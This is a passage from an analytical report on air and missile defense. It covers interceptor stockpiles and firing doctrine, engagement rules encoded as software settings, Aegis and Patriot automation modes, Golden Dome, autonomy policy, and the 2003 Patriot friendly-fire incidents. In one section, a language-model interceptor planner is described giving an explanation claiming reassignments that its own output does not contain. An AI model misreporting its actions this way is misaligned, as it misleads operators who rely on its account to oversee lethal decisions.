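The earlier figure of 6% leakage for two layers, which let through 20% and 30% of threats, holds only if they fail independently. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that something disables both at once. The leakage becomes

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.06 = 10.7\%$$

If the same event also disables a third layer with 30% leakage, adding that layer reduces overall leakage only to 6.7%, and adding more such layers can't reduce it below 5%. At that point, a second independent radar helps more than another stock of interceptors.

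Shared failures of this kind are a practical worry. JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026) describes Iranian strikes on major radars and their links to interceptor batteries. In War on the Rocks, a retired US Air Force general who now works for the maker of IBCS, and discloses that interest, similarly describes fixed radars as vulnerable. Neither source gives a probability, so the 5% is only an illustration.

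A layered defense also needs a rule for which layer fires at which missile. If the outer layer fires at everything and leaves the inner layer only the survivors, it wastes scarce interceptors on threats the inner layer could handle. Suppose 20 missiles arrive, 12 of them with cluster warheads that open too high for the inner layer. The outer layer has 12 interceptors with a kill probability of 0.8, and the inner layer has plenty with a kill probability of 0.7. If the outer layer fires without regard to warhead type, about 7.5 missiles get through on average. If it fires only at the cluster missiles, 4.8 do. This reduction depends on knowing which missiles carry cluster warheads before the warheads open.

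### What the wars of 2025 and 2026 used up

The United States fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s to help defend Israel in its twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, according to estimates in Military Times' *‘Race of attrition’* (2026). Both are used against ballistic missiles. THAAD is the US Army's high-altitude system, and the SM-3 is launched from ships. The war that began on 28 February 2026 used far more. American stocks are classified, so the best public figures come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that works from budget documents and reported use.

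The April estimate in CSIS's *Last Rounds?* covers the 39 days before the ceasefire. *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats its figures of 1,060 to 1,430 Patriot interceptors used from a stock of 2,330, and 190 to 290 THAAD interceptors from about 360. Military Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026) gives the July update. Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky (2026), in *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors*, rely on unnamed sources familiar with an internal inventory report.

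| Estimate | Patriot interceptors used | THAAD interceptors used |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, April 2026 | 45–61% | 53–81% |
| CSIS, July 2026 | about 65% | about 38% |
| Cohen and colleagues' sources, August 2026 | about half | nearly 80% |

The estimates agree fairly well for Patriot but not for THAAD. CSIS's own estimate of the share of THAAD interceptors used fell between April and July, although fighting had resumed, because it raised its estimate of the prewar stock to 452. The government denies that there is a shortage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it a "manufactured story" in June, but Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026) reports that he had earlier said restocking could take "months and years".

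Slow production makes each interceptor more valuable. L.A. Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026) reports prewar output of about 620 Patriot and 96 THAAD interceptors a year, and CSIS says that about half of the Patriot interceptors go to allies. A battery commander who saves an interceptor for use before resupply may therefore be holding it for years.

Firing policy accounts for a good part of interceptor use. Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* estimates that the United Arab Emirates and American units there used about 410 interceptors in two days, assuming 2.5 for each of 165 ballistic missiles. With a kill probability of 0.8, shoot-look-shoot would have needed about 200. The difference is roughly four months of Patriot interceptor production. But both the 2.5 and the 0.8 are assumptions, and the crews may not have had time to check the result of one shot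 before firing again.

Ukrainian crews have had to make this choice explicitly. Digi24's *Dezvăluirea unui comandant ucrainean* reports that standard doctrine calls for two to four interceptors per missile, but one Patriot commander's unit fires only one to save stock. A member of Ukraine's parliament described this as working the system manually, without automation. Against 40 missiles, a unit with 40 interceptors and a kill probability of 0.8 stops about 19 by firing in pairs and 32 by firing singly. If only 20 missiles come, firing singly stops 16 instead of 19 but leaves 20 interceptors. By the break-even rule, single shots are right if the chance of needing those interceptors before resupply is above 20%, and for Ukraine it is surely far higher. Rationing has limits, though. Raufoglu's *Ukraine Critically Short Of Air Defenses* reports a large attack in which Ukraine intercepted no missiles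 at all.

American commanders had begun to ration interceptors too. According to the L.A. Times, US forces did not use their best ones when Iran attacked oil tankers in August, but reportedly fired Patriots soon afterward when rockets threatened American bases in Jordan. Park warns in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that low stocks may force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions.

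How much to hold back for a different war is harder to decide. CSIS describes the administration as choosing to win the present war decisively instead of saving missiles for one that may never happen. That is defensible if a war with China is unlikely before the stocks recover. The argument for saving missiles is that such a war would use interceptors faster. A Heritage Foundation report quoted by Defense One (2026) puts current stocks of four types at under 10% of what a long war with China would require. In terms of the break-even rule, the two sides disagree about how likely that war is and how much harm a missile would do in it. A battery's software can't estimate either, so someone has to set the reserve as policy before the fighting starts.

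Changes in the rate of attack can also mislead a planner. Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, and CSIS reports that launches were down 90% after a week. A planner who set the reserve by the opening rate would have left early threats unopposed to save interceptors for salvos that never came. An enemy can deliberately slow its attacks, though, so a quiet week is weak evidence that the danger has passed.

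### Planners that learn

Reinforcement learning is another way to estimate the value of holding back. A neural network chooses assignments in many simulated attacks, receives a penalty for each loss, and adjusts itself so that choices with low penalties become more frequent. If the simulated attacks include later waves, the network can learn to keep a reserve without anyone calculating one. The transformer-based planner of 2025, which beat selected exact and approximate methods in its own tests, was trained this way. A weakness of this approach is that the network's choices depend on the attacks used in training. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) point out in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* that such methods also need a lot of training data and are hard to interpret.

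Arslan uses machine learning only to decide which of two missiles the planner should deal with first, and conventional software still chooses the interceptors. The 2,700 training examples come from simulated attacks, and each is scored by how much the order changes the estimated chance of a hit. These scores are a better basis for training than the published threat scores that Taşdemir and Atan used, although any error in the simulation will affect them.

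Autenrieb and Ostermann propose using a large language model to assign interceptors to targets. At each decision time, their program sends GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a text listing the distances and closing speeds between all interceptors and targets, the time until each target reaches its asset, the threat levels, the asset priorities and the previous assignment. The model returns a list with one target for each interceptor. A conventional program checks the format, resends the request if the list is malformed, and switches to an ordinary solver after repeated errors. Each response takes one to two seconds.

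Autenrieb and Ostermann tested this in one two-dimensional scenario with three assets, ten targets that flew without maneuvering, and ten interceptors already in the air. All ten targets were intercepted within 290 seconds. The baselines were an exact method for one-to-one assignment, a mixed-integer solver and an auction. They say these performed similarly, but they give no table of results and leave thorough benchmarking to future work.

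The result is weak evidence of the model's planning ability. In the published procedure, the ordinary one-to-one solver supplies the starting assignment, and the model has instructions to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. With ten interceptors, ten steady targets and a good starting plan, a program that returned its input unchanged might have done as well. The test also leaves out everything that makes the dynamic problem hard. Every interceptor must have a target, so the model can't hold any back. There are enough interceptors for every target, and there is no second salvo. The test didn't include maneuvering targets or other language models.

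The paper lists readable explanations among the advantages. Its sample reply includes an explanation that interceptors 4 and 8 have been reassigned to deal with the most urgent threat, but the list of assignments above it is identical to the previous one. An operator who read only the explanation would wrongly believe that both interceptors had new targets.

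## Writing the engagement rules in advance

Whoever sets the interceptor reserve before a fight must also decide which tracks a unit may fire on. Soldiers can follow that decision as an order in words, but the software requires settings, such as a line on the map, a minimum speed or a maximum number of interceptors.

### From an order to a setting

In the United States, the defense secretary approves the standing rules of engagement and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Commanders at every level then write rules for their own missions. These rules must comply with the law and with the rules of the commanders above them. NATO keeps its rules in a separate document, MC 0362/2, which NATO's *AJP-3* lists among its references.

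The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), a field manual, divides the rules for air defense into six categories:

- **Self-defense.** Commanders must do whatever is necessary to protect their forces against air attack, whatever the other rules say.
- **Identification criteria.** These say what makes a track friendly, neutral or hostile. Positive identification uses features of the object itself, such as its appearance or its IFF reply. Procedural identification uses where, when, how high and in what direction it flies.
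- **Weapon control status.** A commander declares free, tight or hold for a particular area and time.
- **Fire control orders.** These apply to a single engagement. "Engage" directs or authorizes a unit to attack a target. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order, and the unit must also stop missiles in flight if it can.
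- **Levels of control.** These name the commander who may authorize a shot, from the theater commander for air defense down to a team leader. The level can differ for ballistic missiles, drones and aircraft.
- **Modes of control.** In centralized mode, a higher headquarters must authorize each engagement. In decentralized mode, it monitors the unit and steps in by exception. In autonomous mode, the unit has lost all communications and follows the last rules it received.

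"Autonomous" here describes a unit cut off from its headquarters, not software that fires by itself. "Weapons hold" is a standing status, while "hold fire" is an order to stop shooting immediately.

Under weapons free, a unit may fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under weapons hold, it may fire only in self-defense or on orders from a higher authority. In practice, free and tight differ in whether the unit may fire at unknown tracks.

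In the earlier example, 50 hostile aircraft and 38 others gave no valid IFF reply. Suppose that only a valid reply counts as positive identification of a friend, and that an aircraft is declared hostile if it gives no valid reply and flies outside the corridors. As before, 45 of the hostile aircraft and 19 of the others are outside the corridors.

| Status | Aircraft the unit may fire on | Hostile | Not hostile |
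|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 88 | 50 | 38 |
| Tight | 64 | 45 | 19 |
| Hold | None, except in self-defense or on order | – | – |

Going from "free" to "tight" halves the number of harmless aircraft at risk, but it also rules out firing on five hostile aircraft that haven't been identified as hostile. The 19 harmless aircraft still at risk are all there because they meet the hostile criteria. A commander therefore has to know those criteria to know what an order of "tight" permits.

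Software for automatic firing needs still more detail. The settings below are invented, but every automatic rule needs something like them.

| Order in words | Possible setting | What the setting leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the air base | A circle of 25 km around it | An aircraft that releases its missile from 40 km |
| Fire only at hostile missiles | Limits on height, speed and course, and no valid IFF reply | Why the object flies that way |
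| Keep friendly traffic safe | A corridor closed to automatic fire | A friendly pilot who has left the corridor |
| Drop no debris on the town | A no-fire area for meeting points | Wind that carries debris into the town |
| Save interceptors | Eight at most | What the next missile is aimed at |

Self-defense is the hardest of the six categories to convert. The Joint Chiefs' rules let a unit commander respond to a hostile act or to "demonstrated hostile intent", but no sensor measures intent. According to the U.S. Air Force, self-defense may or may not include defending others, and commanders normally specify which in special instructions. If a hospital stands next to the battery, someone has to decide beforehand whether the automatic self-defense rule also protects it.

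### Aegis and Patriot, mode by mode

The two American systems offer nearly the same steps from manual work to automatic fire. The comparison by Kahn and colleagues runs as follows:

| Step | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies tracks | The operator judges each track by its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions | The same |
| The software identifies tracks | Three doctrines, which the crew can activate singly or together. One sends IFF queries within a set area, one labels tracks by location, speed, IFF reply and course, and one removes clutter from the display | One automatic identification mode, which labels tracks by location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions |
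| The software recommends and a person fires | "Auto SM" doctrine identifies threatening targets and notifies the crew (SM stands for Standard Missile) | Semiautomatic engagement mode identifies and ranks threatening targets |
| The software fires and a person can halt it | "Auto-Special" doctrine fires at threats that meet set parameters | Automatic engagement mode does the same |

The last row is practically identical, and the main difference is in the second row. An Aegis crew can automate IFF queries in one area and still label every track by hand, while the Patriot mode automates labeling as a whole.

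The Army and Navy also adopted different practices for similar systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, whereas Navy training favored decisions by the crew, and sailors can identify tracks themselves even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Much of this public evidence is old, and current settings may differ. But the evidence shows that an outsider can't tell from the list of modes alone how much a person decides aboard a given ship or in a given battery.

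### A rule with an area, a target and limits

An Aegis doctrine statement ties an automatic action to an area and to the properties of a track. Its logic is roughly

$$\text{act} = (\text{track is in the area}) \wedge (\text{its properties match}) \wedge \neg(\text{an exception applies})$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". ARI, an American group that works on AI policy, contrasts such fixed if-then code with machine learning. The same input always produces the same output, and engineers can trace why. That is a real advantage when they investigate an accident. It helps less when an officer writes a rule, because the officer has to guess which inputs will come.

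Consider an invented rule for one battery:

> From 02:00 to 06:00 tonight, the battery fires automatically at low-flying cruise missiles that approach the air base. A track counts as such a missile if it is within 25 km of the base, below 500 m, faster than 200 m/s and headed within 10 degrees of the base, and has answered none of three IFF queries. The battery fires two interceptors at each such track and no more than eight in all. It does not fire automatically at a track inside the eastern flight corridor, or at one that the interceptor would meet over the town. If it does not fire at an unidentified track, it refers the track to the operator.

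At 03:00, three tracks are inside the circle:

| | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the base | 20 km | 15 km | 21 km |
| Height | 100 m | 300 m | 80 m |
| Speed | 240 m/s | 220 m/s | 240 m/s |
| Course, relative to the base | 2° off | 1° off | 4° off |
| Valid IFF reply | None | None | None |
| In the eastern corridor | No | Yes | No |
| Meeting point over the town | No | No | No |
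| Result | Battery fires two | Operator decides | Battery fires two |

Track 1 is an enemy cruise missile, the kind of target the rule was meant for. Track 2 is a friendly jet with a broken transponder. It meets all the hostile criteria, and only the corridor exception protects it.

Track 3 is a friendly cruise missile. A ship launched it at a target on the far side of the base, and the strike planner used the base as a landmark for the missile's route. The missile has no transponder. The rule's author assumed that anything low, fast, silent and headed for the base must be an enemy, and didn't think of friendly objects that can't answer a query.

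The software has applied the rule correctly, so checking the code would find no errors. Better radar wouldn't help much, because the measurements are already accurate. The missing fact is the ship's strike plan, which is at another headquarters. The operator could halt the launch in time only if they already knew about the strike.

An exception for the friendly missile's route would also make the battery refer enemy missiles on that route to the operator, so every exception that protects a friendly missile weakens the defense. A standing requirement that strike planners send the battery their routes and launch times would probably work better, because the battery could then suspend the rule for a few minutes.

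No author can list every case, so the criteria will sometimes be wrong, and that is when the limits matter most. If the ship launches ten missiles along the same route, the battery fires at four and refers the other six to the operator. Without the ammunition limit, it would fire at all ten. In a real attack by ten enemy missiles, the same limit leaves six for the operator to judge. The author's choice of eight interceptors therefore sets both how many attackers the battery can handle automatically and how many friends it can shoot at before a person has to act.

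The time limit matters most if communications fail. A battery that has lost contact follows the last rules it received, so a rule with no end time would stay in force after the situation that justified it has ended. This rule expires at 06:00 even if nobody can reach the crew.

### What a test can rule out

The author could run the rule on recorded air traffic before activating it. Suppose the recordings contain 600 friendly tracks that crossed the area, and the rule would have fired at none of them. If $p$ is the chance of firing at a friendly track, the chance of a clean result is

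$$(1-p)^{600}$$

The probability of a test with no errors falls to 5% at $p$ = 0.5%, so the true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 200 even after a perfect test. If 200 friendly tracks cross the area each night, that rate would mean an average of one wrongful engagement a night. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 friendly tracks without an error.

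Even that many would not help with track 3 if the recordings came from nights without a cruise missile strike. The calculation holds only if future traffic resembles the recordings, and a new phase of a war changes the traffic. Exercises can add cases missing from the recordings, such as damaged aircraft or an ally with different equipment, especially if someone who did not write the rules invents them.

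Monitoring after deployment would catch some of the rest, but it may not happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The sample is small and covers various tools, not specifically air defense.

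### Who may change a rule, and how fast

Who can change a rule depends on the rule. According to the Army manual, the joint force commander, who commands all the services in a theater, approves the theater's rules of engagement. The area air defense commander or a delegated subordinate declares the weapon control status. A fire control order can be sent by voice or data link during a fight. Changes to the program itself have to come from its makers, and in 1991 the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran ten days after its release.

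Numbers inside an existing rule fall between these extremes. Suppose that at three in the morning an officer lowers the minimum speed from 200 to 150 m/s in response to slower enemy missiles. The program does not change, but the rule now also covers many propeller-driven transport planes. The quickest changes are therefore likely to get the least testing, even when they put new kinds of aircraft at risk. A sensible precaution would be to let an officer narrow a rule immediately, but to require a second person and a test on recorded traffic before widening it.

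The Army manual has a similar asymmetry for air-raid warnings. Subordinate commanders may issue a higher warning than the theater's baseline but not a lower one, so they can always add protection.

Slow or missing authority also causes problems. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) recount in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that the base detected the drones but could not establish their intent, and that nobody held the authority to act.

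Defense Secretary Hegseth addressed part of this problem in a memo on counter-drone weapons that he signed on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that his department issued a corrected copy in November. The memo speeds up the delivery of equipment but doesn't change the rules on its operational use, so it would not by itself have given anyone at Langley permission to fire. It also leaves reviewers to judge what counts as a material change, and they could easily consider a lower speed limit too minor to qualify.

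### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

The largest current plan for such rules is Golden Dome, a missile shield for the United States with some sensors and interceptors in orbit. On 14 September 2026 its program manager, General Michael Guetlein, said that its command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation."

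Three operators who need five seconds per track can judge 36 tracks in a minute. In that time they can approve every shot against 30 missiles, but only about one in eight against 300. A fixed level of automation would therefore either take decisions from operators who had time to make them or leave most of a large attack unopposed.

Gopalaswamy and Dant accept that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in the time available. They object that Guetlein has described a slider without saying who moves it. Somebody has to decide whether the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system then handles on its own, and what it does with a track that could be either a launch or debris. They consider these questions of authority as well as engineering, and want the rules written and rehearsed long before anyone needs them.

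The objection is sound, because the decision to move the slider is itself an engagement rule and can fail in the same way. Suppose the system switches to automatic fire when there are more than 36 tracks. One missile that breaks into 40 pieces would trigger the switch when the software is least able to identify what it is tracking. An enemy could also trigger it with cheap decoys. If the switch instead needs a general's consent, the general has to give it within the first minute or so of an attack, probably based on the same track count.

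Rules for returning to less automation are just as important. One option is to let any crew return to per-action approval at once, while only a senior commander can increase automation. That limits the damage from a mistaken increase in automation, but a nervous crew that returned to per-action approval during a real saturation attack could leave most of the incoming missiles unopposed. The choice depends on which error would be worse, and that is much less obvious for a shield against nuclear missiles than for a battery at an air base.

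Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and work in the industry that hopes to build it, so they have an interest in their conclusion that the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors but has not yet bought the rules that connect them. The program's tests partly address this criticism. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first two large tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, and that larger tests should follow if Congress funds them. Those tests could show that the links work, but the public account doesn't specify whether they included a change from human approval to automatic fire, or who would have ordered it.

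### What law and policy require

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in its January 2023 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A system that an operator supervises and can halt still counts as autonomous, so the definition covers Patriot in its automatic engagement mode. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

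Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. A substantial change in its algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. But the directive exempts supervised systems that select and engage objects, not people, in local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. The exemption covers the defense of installations and vehicles or ships with people in or aboard them. An Aegis cruiser defending itself against a salvo of missiles fits it well. Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would probably need the full review, because defending a whole country is hard to describe as local defense.

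A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". If this means a person approves each shot, the exemption contradicts it. The claim is defensible if it means only that people set the limits and can halt the system, but most listeners would imagine much stronger control.

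The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public. In a letter a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The safeguards he saw at stake included limits on where a system may operate and a way to terminate its actions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favors a limited update to the definitions.

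Congress has so far added little that would restrict air defense. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (U.S. Congress) deals with notifying lawmakers of waivers under the directive. Two proposals from June 2026 would go further. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would write requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly's provision in the annual defense bill would ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force.

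ARI proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system may use lethal force, but would exclude time-critical defensive systems. The exclusion is hard to avoid, since five seconds is ten times as long as the half second left for a decision near Gaza. But because of it, the proposal would not protect anyone from a badly written rule in such a system.

The main international talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has been trying to settle elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons by its deadline, the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its drafts have included limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. The invented rule for the air base already includes all of these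 limits, and under it the system would still have fired at the friendly missile.

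## Supervising an automatic system in the seconds available

A person who must approve each shot has about the same few seconds to decide as one who can only halt it. The battery holds fire if the approver hesitates, but in automatic operation it fires unless the supervisor stops it in time. Either person is useful only if they can recognize a bad shot in those seconds.

### Who decides to launch at Iron Dome

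Most accounts of Iron Dome, including those in Defense Update and Israel Today, describe an operator approving each action. The operator can also reject the proposed firing plan and choose another, or order a particular launcher to fire.

Lieutenant Dima Kisilov was on shift near Eilat in February 2017 when four rockets came from the Sinai Peninsula. "There's no such thing as auto-pilot," he says in Ynetnews' *Trigger fingers*. He explains that the radar also picks up birds and clouds. Even when the object is a rocket, the crew has to judge whether it threatens Israel or belongs to the fighting inside Sinai. Kisilov had at most 15 seconds to decide. He asked the technician, whose screen showed slightly different data, and decided to fire, all within 14 seconds.

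Other descriptions give the software a larger role. Israel Defense's *The Dome vs. the Qassam* calls "the lion's share" of the process automatic, and All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* describes the choice between Iron Dome and Israel's other systems as largely automatic too. Neither contradicts Kisilov, because software can do the tracking, prediction and planning while a person still consents to the launch.

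Iron Dome launched interceptors one Sunday night in March 2018 although nobody had fired a rocket at Israel. Brigadier General Tzvika Haimovich, head of the Air Defense Command, told Israel Hayom (2018) that the system engaged because "it's calibrated to be overly sensitive". He also said that there had been no human error and that the troops had used discretion.

The remark about calibration suggests that the software fired, but the remark about discretion suggests that people did. Probably the sensitive settings made something harmless look like a threat, and the crew approved the launch as its orders required. Kisilov is the best witness to what a crew did on one night, since he made the decision himself. But he was describing his own success in an interview alongside his commander, and an army has reasons to present its soldiers as in control. Crews probably did normally approve each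 launch in those years. It is unclear from these accounts whether Iron Dome can also fire by itself, or whether crews have used such a mode in the much larger attacks since then.

Kisilov's 14 seconds would also be too long for the town nearest Gaza, where the earlier estimate left half a second. Even with five more seconds, a crew could hardly compare two screens. Ynetnews' *‘Failures happen, you can’t stop’* describes a typical shift in which five soldiers work in one control trailer for about three and a half hours. Short shifts help the crew stay alert but don't give them more time to respond to a rocket.

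### Three friendly-fire incidents in 2003

The best-documented failures of supervision occurred during the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot units and its allies another 22. The units were deployed to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

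| | British Tornado | US Air Force F-16 | US Navy F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March | 25 March | 2 April |
| Error | Software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile | Pilot took a Patriot battery for an enemy one | Software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist |
| Patriot's mode | Disputed, probably semi-automatic | Not reported | Probably automatic |
| Crew's time | Under 10 seconds | Not reported | Not reported |
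| Deaths | 2 | None reported | 1 |

The Tornado did not answer the battery's IFF query, and its track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired in self-defense. Hawley (2007), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on its study of the shootdowns, writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that they had less than ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts (2021) write in *Meaning-less Human Control* that a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training had to make the decision. They date the incident to 24 March, but the British accident summary they cite has 22 March in its file name.

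The battery's crew were also still waiting for their communications equipment to arrive from the United States, according to the British inquiry cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. They could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, so they had no wider picture of the air traffic to check the software's label against.

The accounts differ on whether the Patriots were in automatic or semi-automatic mode. Bode and Watts write that American Patriots ran in automatic mode in this war, while Kahn and colleagues place some of the incidents in semi-automatic mode. The British summary says the crew launched the missile once the track had met the criteria, and Brookings says they acted on the system's recommendation. A person therefore probably confirmed the shot at the Tornado. The British inquiry's list of causes includes "autonomous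 Patriot battery operation", but this may refer to the battery's isolation from headquarters rather than its software mode.

Three days later, another Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. A cockpit warning alerted the pilot, who mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. This time a human made the misidentification, again from one alarming signal. Bode and Watts say the attack destroyed the battery.

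After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew toward the false track, searched for a target with its own sensor, and found the F/A-18.

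Brookings gives a different version, taken from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which the operator approved the system's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Hawley's description of the mode probably deserves more weight because he had access to the inquiry documents. But the two versions may describe the same act, if making the launchers ready was the approval.

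The safeguard introduced after the Tornado was shot down had changed what "ready" meant. It had been an order to prepare, but with the software in automatic mode it became consent to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had followed their training and the board was judging with hindsight.

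### How rare errors become a third of the targets

Patriot did its main job well in this war. The Defense Science Board reports that nine ballistic missiles threatened defended areas, and that Patriot intercepted eight of them and probably the ninth. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Suppose the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 sorties. The expected number of false targets is

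$$\frac{41{,}000}{10{,}000} = 4.1$$

About four friendly aircraft and the nine real missiles make about 13 tracks labeled as missiles, of which 31% are friendly. To bring that share down to 1%, the software could mislabel a friendly aircraft only once in about 450,000 sorties. American units actually engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their targets were friendly, and they shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The software's error rate was far lower per radar observation than per sortie, because some 60 units could each have seen the same aircraft, making millions of possible observations.

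If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same 4.1 false targets would have been less than half a percent of the total. The crews' habit of trusting the software suited a war with that many missiles.

The ratio also determines whether a human veto helps. Let $F$ be the number of false targets and $M$ the number of real missiles. Suppose the operator rejects a share $a$ of the false targets and, by mistake, a share $b$ of the real ones. If every interceptor hits, and losing an aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, the veto is worth having when

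$$a \times F > b \times M$$

An operator might reject half of the false targets and 5% of the real ones. With 4.1 false targets and nine missiles, this operator would save two aircraft and let through 0.45 missiles on average. With 900 missiles and the same number of false targets, the operator would still save two aircraft but let 45 missiles through. The number of missiles let through equals the number of aircraft saved when there are about 41 missiles. The right amount of human involvement therefore depends on how many missiles and false targets there are, and the crews of 2003 were using habits meant for a different mix of the two.

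### What the investigators found

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The IFF equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Data links between Patriot and other systems were too weak to give crews a common air picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating rules, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended fixing IFF, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control.

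The Army Research Laboratory examined why the crews had so little ability to catch errors. According to Hawley, earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but developers didn't fully fix the fault and the training courses never covered it. In the formula, $a$ was close to zero, because a crew that doesn't know which tracks the software gets wrong has no reason to reject any of them.

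Poor training made this worse. The Army's own inquiry criticized the training for relying on rote drills, and inexperienced soldiers often held key posts. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the laboratory's study, described the crews' work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley argues that even well-trained people are bad at this kind of monitoring, because they lose track of what the system is doing and then need time to catch up.

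Patriot's automatic mode used engagement logic adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war a commander would accept a high risk of mistakes. When Patriot entered service, the guidance for crews was not to use automatic mode. That changed after 1991, when the Army came to believe that the mode had worked well against Iraqi Scuds. The Army then reduced crew experience and training.

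Hawley has a stake in this account because he had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper. But he wrote that warning 11 years before the accidents, so it was not hindsight, and a separate investigation by the Defense Science Board also criticized the habit of trusting the software.

### The Army's habits and the Navy's

Patriot and Aegis offer nearly the same modes, so Kahn and colleagues use them to study how an organization's habits affect operators. They cite the Army's training culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Aboard an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track.

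A 1991 Navy training manual also warns that IFF may not be working properly and says that a ship should send aircraft to look at a silent contact. If time is short and no correct reply comes, however, sailors must assume that the contact is an enemy. The earlier calculation with silent aircraft showed that a missing reply can be a poor guide when most of the traffic is harmless.

The Navy's habits failed in 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew still fired. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk. The comparison can't show which service is safer, because ships and land batteries face different traffic and each service's record includes only a handful of errors.

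### Experiments on automation bias

Combat records rarely show how often a crew would have accepted bad advice, because most advice is good, but an experiment can supply bad advice deliberately. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe their study, *What is Human in Judgment*, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, tested in 2022, who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

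Participants saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they gave a first answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. They were told that the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

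| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
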